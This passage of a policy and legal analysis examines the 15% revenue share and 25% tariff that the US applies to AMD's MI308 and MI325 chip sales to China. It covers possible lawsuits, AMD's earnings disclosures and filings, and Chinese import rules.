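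### Why tax the import?

The 25% tariff has a stronger legal basis than the 15% revenue share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows taxes on imports, and the president can rely on Section 232 to impose the tariff. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Section 232 allows the president to charge money for imports as well as limit their quantity. In February 2026, the Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, and it contrasted that law with Section 232, which does.

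Supporters can also point out that the tariff and the licenses don't cover exactly the same chips. A company could export US-made chips to China without paying the tariff, while importers might still have to pay it on some chips for domestic use. The Congressional Research Service mentions both points as reasons a court might treat the charge as a real import duty. The MI300X seems to be another mismatch, since it meets the BIS rule's performance limits but falls outside the tariff.

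Critics answer that the government requires AMD to import the chip, then taxes the import and refuses a refund when the chip leaves. Without the testing rule, AMD would have little reason to bring an MI325X made in Taiwan to the United States on its way to China. Dong describes the arrangement as moving the collection point from BIS's licensing desk to customs. The Congressional Research Service notes that Section 232 lets the president use tariffs to adjust imports, but that here he may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

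The official reason for the tariff also doesn't fit the chips it covers very well. The proclamation relies on the commerce secretary's finding that America depends too heavily on foreign semiconductors. Taxing chips that are only passing through the country does little to reduce that dependence, and the proclamation exempts most of the chips that Americans use. Trump had announced the basic bargain in August, four months before the secretary delivered his report.

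The new route also weakens the government's legal position. Once the chips travel through the United States, officials can no longer argue that they aren't exported from an American state. The tariff is also hard to defend as a user fee, because it is a percentage of the chips' value and an independent laboratory does the testing. ECRA's ban may still apply, because a tariff designed to collect money on licensed sales could be a fee "in connection with" the licenses, even though customs officers collect it.

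The Congressional Research Service takes no position on whether the arrangement is lawful. The critics' account of what the tariff does is more persuasive, but courts have traditionally given presidents some deference on tariffs, and a judge who focused on where the government collects the money could uphold the tariff. Neither argument would support the 15% charge on the MI308, which no tariff proclamation covers.

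### Who could sue

AMD would be the obvious plaintiff if it paid. U.S. Shoe paid the harbor tax, sued for a refund and won, and about 4,000 similar cases were then pending in the Court of International Trade. But unlike those exporters, AMD needs the government's permission for its next shipment, and officials could respond to a lawsuit by refusing its licenses. On a $100 million sale, AMD would risk the $85 million it could keep in order to recover the other $15 million.

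Anyone else would have to show "standing", meaning a concrete injury that the government's action caused and a court could remedy. Dong argues that many companies could, including rival chipmakers, cloud providers that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American AI companies whose Chinese competitors would get better chips. Dong reasons that these companies can trace their losses to the illegal condition, since Trump suggested that he granted the licenses because of the payments.

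If a court struck down only the payment, BIS could leave the licenses in place, and a competitor would be no better off. The competitor would have to persuade the court that the licenses should be struck down too. A competitor's case would also be harder to make about the MI308 than about Nvidia's chips, because AMD expected much smaller sales and a rival would struggle to show that it had lost business because of them.

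California might have a simpler case. AMD has its headquarters there, and if paying Washington lowered the company's taxable income, it could owe the state less tax. California would be challenging the charge itself, so it would not have to prove that AMD would otherwise have been refused a license. But it would need to show a specific loss of tax revenue, so AMD would first have to make sales and pay the charge.

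A plaintiff with standing would also have to contend with ECRA's exemption of BIS from the usual law under which courts review federal agencies. Dong thinks a challenge could still proceed, because judges can stop an agency that plainly violates a specific statutory prohibition, and ECRA does not block constitutional claims. Two earlier challenges to BIS's authority had failed to identify such a prohibition, but the fee ban is explicit.

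The lawsuits that did follow were more limited. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reported that two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on January 14, 2026, for records of its payment agreements with the Commerce Department. They claimed that ECRA forbade the payments but did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. In March an Intel investor sued Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Intel's chief executive over the government's purchase of a 10% stake in Intel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). That case did not involve export licenses.

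Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called the August agreement a "creative taxation" scheme, and his bill to refund license fees would add a remedy that ECRA's ban does not specify. By late 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the 15% revenue share, and the administration appears not to have published an opinion defending it. The Congressional Research Service warned in March that if nobody with standing sued over the January arrangement, Congress's response might determine in practice whether the president could keep making such deals.

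## What AMD said, shipped and disclosed after the agreement

By November 2025 AMD had licenses for the MI308 but had not yet sold any under them. On the November 4 earnings call, Jean Hu said third-quarter revenue of $9.2 billion included nothing from MI308 shipments to China. The fourth-quarter forecast of about $9.6 billion also excluded them, according to the company's transcript (AMD, 2025).

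Joe Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked whether AMD was ready to ship and how much difference the chip could make. "We have received some licenses for MI308," Su answered, and she thanked the administration. But she called the situation "pretty dynamic" and said AMD was still working out with its customers how much they wanted. Moore then asked whether AMD would have to rebuild its stock. Su said AMD still had unfinished chips and would "have to see how the demand environment shapes up".

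In August, AMD was waiting for BIS to act on its license applications. By November, it had at least some of the approvals but was unsure whether customers would buy.

### Su's promise to pay

On December 4, 2025, Su said at a Wired magazine conference in San Francisco that AMD had licenses to ship some MI308s to China and was prepared to pay the US government 15% if it shipped them. Cherney, Nellis and Che reported her remarks in *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025). Until then, the public evidence that AMD had accepted the charge had come mostly from Trump and unnamed sources.

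The article paraphrases Su, so the word "tax" in its headline may not be hers. If she did call the charge a tax, that would help anyone who wanted to challenge it under the Export Clause. She was describing what AMD would do if it shipped the chips, and the article does not report her saying when or how AMD would pay.

### The $390 million of sales

AMD reported on February 3, 2026 that it took in about $390 million from MI308 sales to China in the fourth quarter of 2025. The quarter ended on December 27, and the company later said it had begun shipping "at the end of fiscal 2025". Su was still saying "if" about shipments on December 4, so most of the chips probably left in the last few weeks of the year.

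AMD's November forecast did not include any revenue from MI308 sales to China. Total revenue for the quarter was about $10.3 billion. Without those sales, it would have been about $9.9 billion, at the top of the forecast range.

Su told analysts in February that the orders dated from very early in 2025, before BIS imposed the license requirement. The sales are therefore weak evidence of whether Chinese companies wanted to place new orders after the August agreement, but they show that some customers were still willing to take delivery most of a year after ordering. Su had evidently not been sure of that in November. AMD forecast about $100 million of MI308 sales for the first quarter of 2026 and declined to forecast further sales from China after that.

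A 15% share of the $390 million in fourth-quarter MI308 sales is $58.5 million. The sales were about 1% of AMD's 2025 revenue of $34.6 billion, and about a quarter of the $1.5 billion that Hu had expected the license requirement to cost AMD that year. AMD's *Segment Reporting* shows that the company's sales in China, including Hong Kong, rose from $6.2 billion in 2024 to $7.8 billion in 2025, making China its second-largest market after the United States. The MI308 sales were about 5% of the 2025 figure.

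In the same quarter, AMD reversed about $360 million of the roughly $800 million it had charged against the MI308 earlier in the year. AMD had already counted the cost of its MI308 inventory as a loss, so it could take back part of that loss when it sold some of the chips. This accounting gain was separate from the $390 million of revenue. The net charge for 2025 was about $440 million.

The remaining $440 million in charges gives a rough idea of what AMD could still sell without making many new chips. If every $360 million in charges corresponded to $390 million in sales, the rest of the stock would bring in just under $480 million, including the $100 million forecast for early 2026. The real figure could be quite different, because the charges also covered commitments to buy parts and AMD has not matched the release to particular chips.

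The written-down stock also helps explain why Su would agree to the 15%. AMD had already paid most of the cost of those chips, and it had designed them for China, where it now needed permission to sell them. On $390 million of sales, it could keep $331.5 million after paying the government, minus the cost of finishing the chips. If it refused to pay and lost the licenses, it would probably recover very little.

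Making new MI308s would be a harder decision. AMD would have to cover the whole cost of making them from the remaining 85% of revenue, and Hu had already placed the MI308's margin at the low end for AMD's data center graphics chips. AMD might also need factory capacity and memory that it could use for newer chips, on which it owes no revenue share. In November Su had said the supply of AI chips was tight across the industry.

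### What AMD's filings say about the 15%

AMD's annual report, filed in February 2026, is much more guarded than Su was in December. It says that in August 2025 US officials "expressed an expectation" that the government would receive 15% of revenue from licensed MI308 sales to China. It adds that the government has not published a regulation establishing the requirement. The report does not mention an agreement or Su's statement that AMD was ready to pay.

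The report then warns that "any request for a percentage of the revenue" could expose AMD to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors not subject to such arrangements. It does not say who might sue. The danger was real, since two Nvidia shareholders had gone to court the month before for records of that company's payment agreements.

Su's promise and the filing do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can be willing to pay and still tell investors that the demand has no published legal basis. But AMD had shipped $390 million of MI308s by the time it filed, so Su's condition had been met. The warning does not make clear whether AMD now owed $58.5 million, or 15% of those sales, which an investor would reasonably want to know.

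AMD's quarterly report of August 2026 repeats the passage on the 15% from six months earlier, including the statement that no regulation existed "to date". The passage does not mention a payment or any money set aside for one.

The wording fits best with the government not having formally asked for the money. AMD describes "any request" as something that might happen, and companies can get into trouble with investors for presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has already come true. But this is far from conclusive, because Nvidia had used almost the same language about the H20 in its August 2025 quarterly report, and AMD may have adopted a cautious formula and kept it. Lawyers often carry such passages over from one report to the next.

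AMD could also have paid, or prepared to pay, without drawing attention to it. Under US accounting rules, a company generally has to record a liability once a payment is probable and it can estimate the amount. Su had said AMD was prepared to pay, and anyone could calculate the amount from the sales figure. But that amount, $58.5 million, is less than 0.2% of AMD's annual revenue, small enough to be included in a larger line of the accounts. As of late 2026, AMD does not appear to have said publicly whether it has paid, and the government does not appear to have announced receiving a payment from AMD.

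AMD wrote more definitely about the tariff on its more powerful MI325 chips. The August report states that any MI325 shipped to China under its licenses "will be subject to a 25% tariff" when it enters the United States for inspection. AMD could cite a proclamation and a rule for that tariff, but for the MI308 it had only officials' statements.

### Beijing's side of the market

Even with a US license, AMD's MI308 sales depend on customer demand and "China's import control rules", according to the company's annual report. Beijing can influence both.

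By the time Su spoke in December, the Chinese government had issued guidance requiring new data center projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to Cherney and colleagues. As they describe it, the guidance would not stop a privately funded company from buying MI308s, but it would shrink the market, and private companies might choose domestic chips too. The guidance came after AMD's customers had placed their orders, which may be why Su was unsure in November whether they still wanted the chips.

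Nvidia's experience suggests that new demand was weak. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in November 2025 that H20 sales had been only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in late October. She said large orders had never materialized, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Nvidia had received its first licenses in August, ahead of AMD as far as the public reports show. AMD is a much smaller supplier of AI chips, yet it sold almost eight times as much in the following months, most likely because of the old orders. AMD's $390 million is therefore poor evidence that Chinese buyers preferred the MI308 to the H20, or that Beijing was favoring AMD.

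In May 2026 Su visited China and met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads its trade negotiations with the United States and had influence over whether AMD's chips could enter China. The meeting does not seem to have settled the matter, since in August AMD was still telling investors it did not know whether China would admit any of its MI325 chips.

The US government had licensed some of those MI325 sales in February. AMD would owe the 25% tariff before the chips went on to China, so it would presumably want some assurance from Beijing before shipping any.

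China's State Council, its cabinet, issued two sets of regulations in 2026 that added a different kind of risk. Decree No. 834 concerns the security of industrial and supply chains, and Decree No. 835 concerns what Beijing considers improper attempts by foreign governments to apply their laws abroad. AMD said in its August report that the decrees expand the authorities' powers to investigate, restrict and impose countermeasures on foreign companies that carry out foreign export controls.

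AMD must comply with American export controls. Its licenses cover only certain Chinese customers, so it must turn others away, and a rejected customer could complain that AMD was applying a foreign restriction against it. China could then penalize AMD for complying with American rules. AMD presents this as a possibility and does not report that China has taken any action against it under the decrees.

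AMD had $7.8 billion of sales in China in 2025, mostly from products other than the MI308. If Beijing used the decrees against the company, it could put far more revenue at risk than the MI308 had ever brought in. AMD also holds stakes in two Chinese joint ventures that the US government put on a trade blacklist in 2019, so it has been caught between the two governments before.

### AI chip sales to China in 2026

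AMD stopped giving figures for the MI308 in its quarterly forecasts after February 2026. It had said in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026 whether its forecasts included MI308 sales. It then forecast revenue of about $11.2 billion for the second quarter without mentioning the chip (AMD, 2026), and three months later it again left the chip out when it forecast about $13 billion for the third. The omission suggests that AMD expected sales too small or too uncertain to single out, though it doesn't prove that there were none.

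| Quarter | MI308 sales to China | 15% of those sales |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | None | None |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About $390 million | $58.5 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $100 million (forecast) | $15 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Not mentioned in AMD's forecast | Unknown |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Not mentioned in AMD's forecast | Unknown |

If the first-quarter forecast was right, AMD sold about $490 million of MI308s in the two quarters, and the government's 15% share would be $73.5 million. That is about a third of the $225 million the government would have received on the sales AMD expected to lose in 2025.

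AMD's other business grew so fast that the MI308 mattered less and less to the company. On the November 2025 call, Su said that an agreement to supply OpenAI could bring in well over $100 billion over the next few years. On November 3, 2026, she reported record quarterly data center revenue of $8.5 billion, up 97% from a year earlier (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Another $390 million of MI308 sales would have been less than 5% of that revenue.

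By late 2026, AMD had US licenses for some sales of both the MI308 and the MI325. Its MI308 buyers were mainly customers who had ordered the chip before the restrictions. As of August, AMD was still waiting to learn whether China would allow imports of the MI325.
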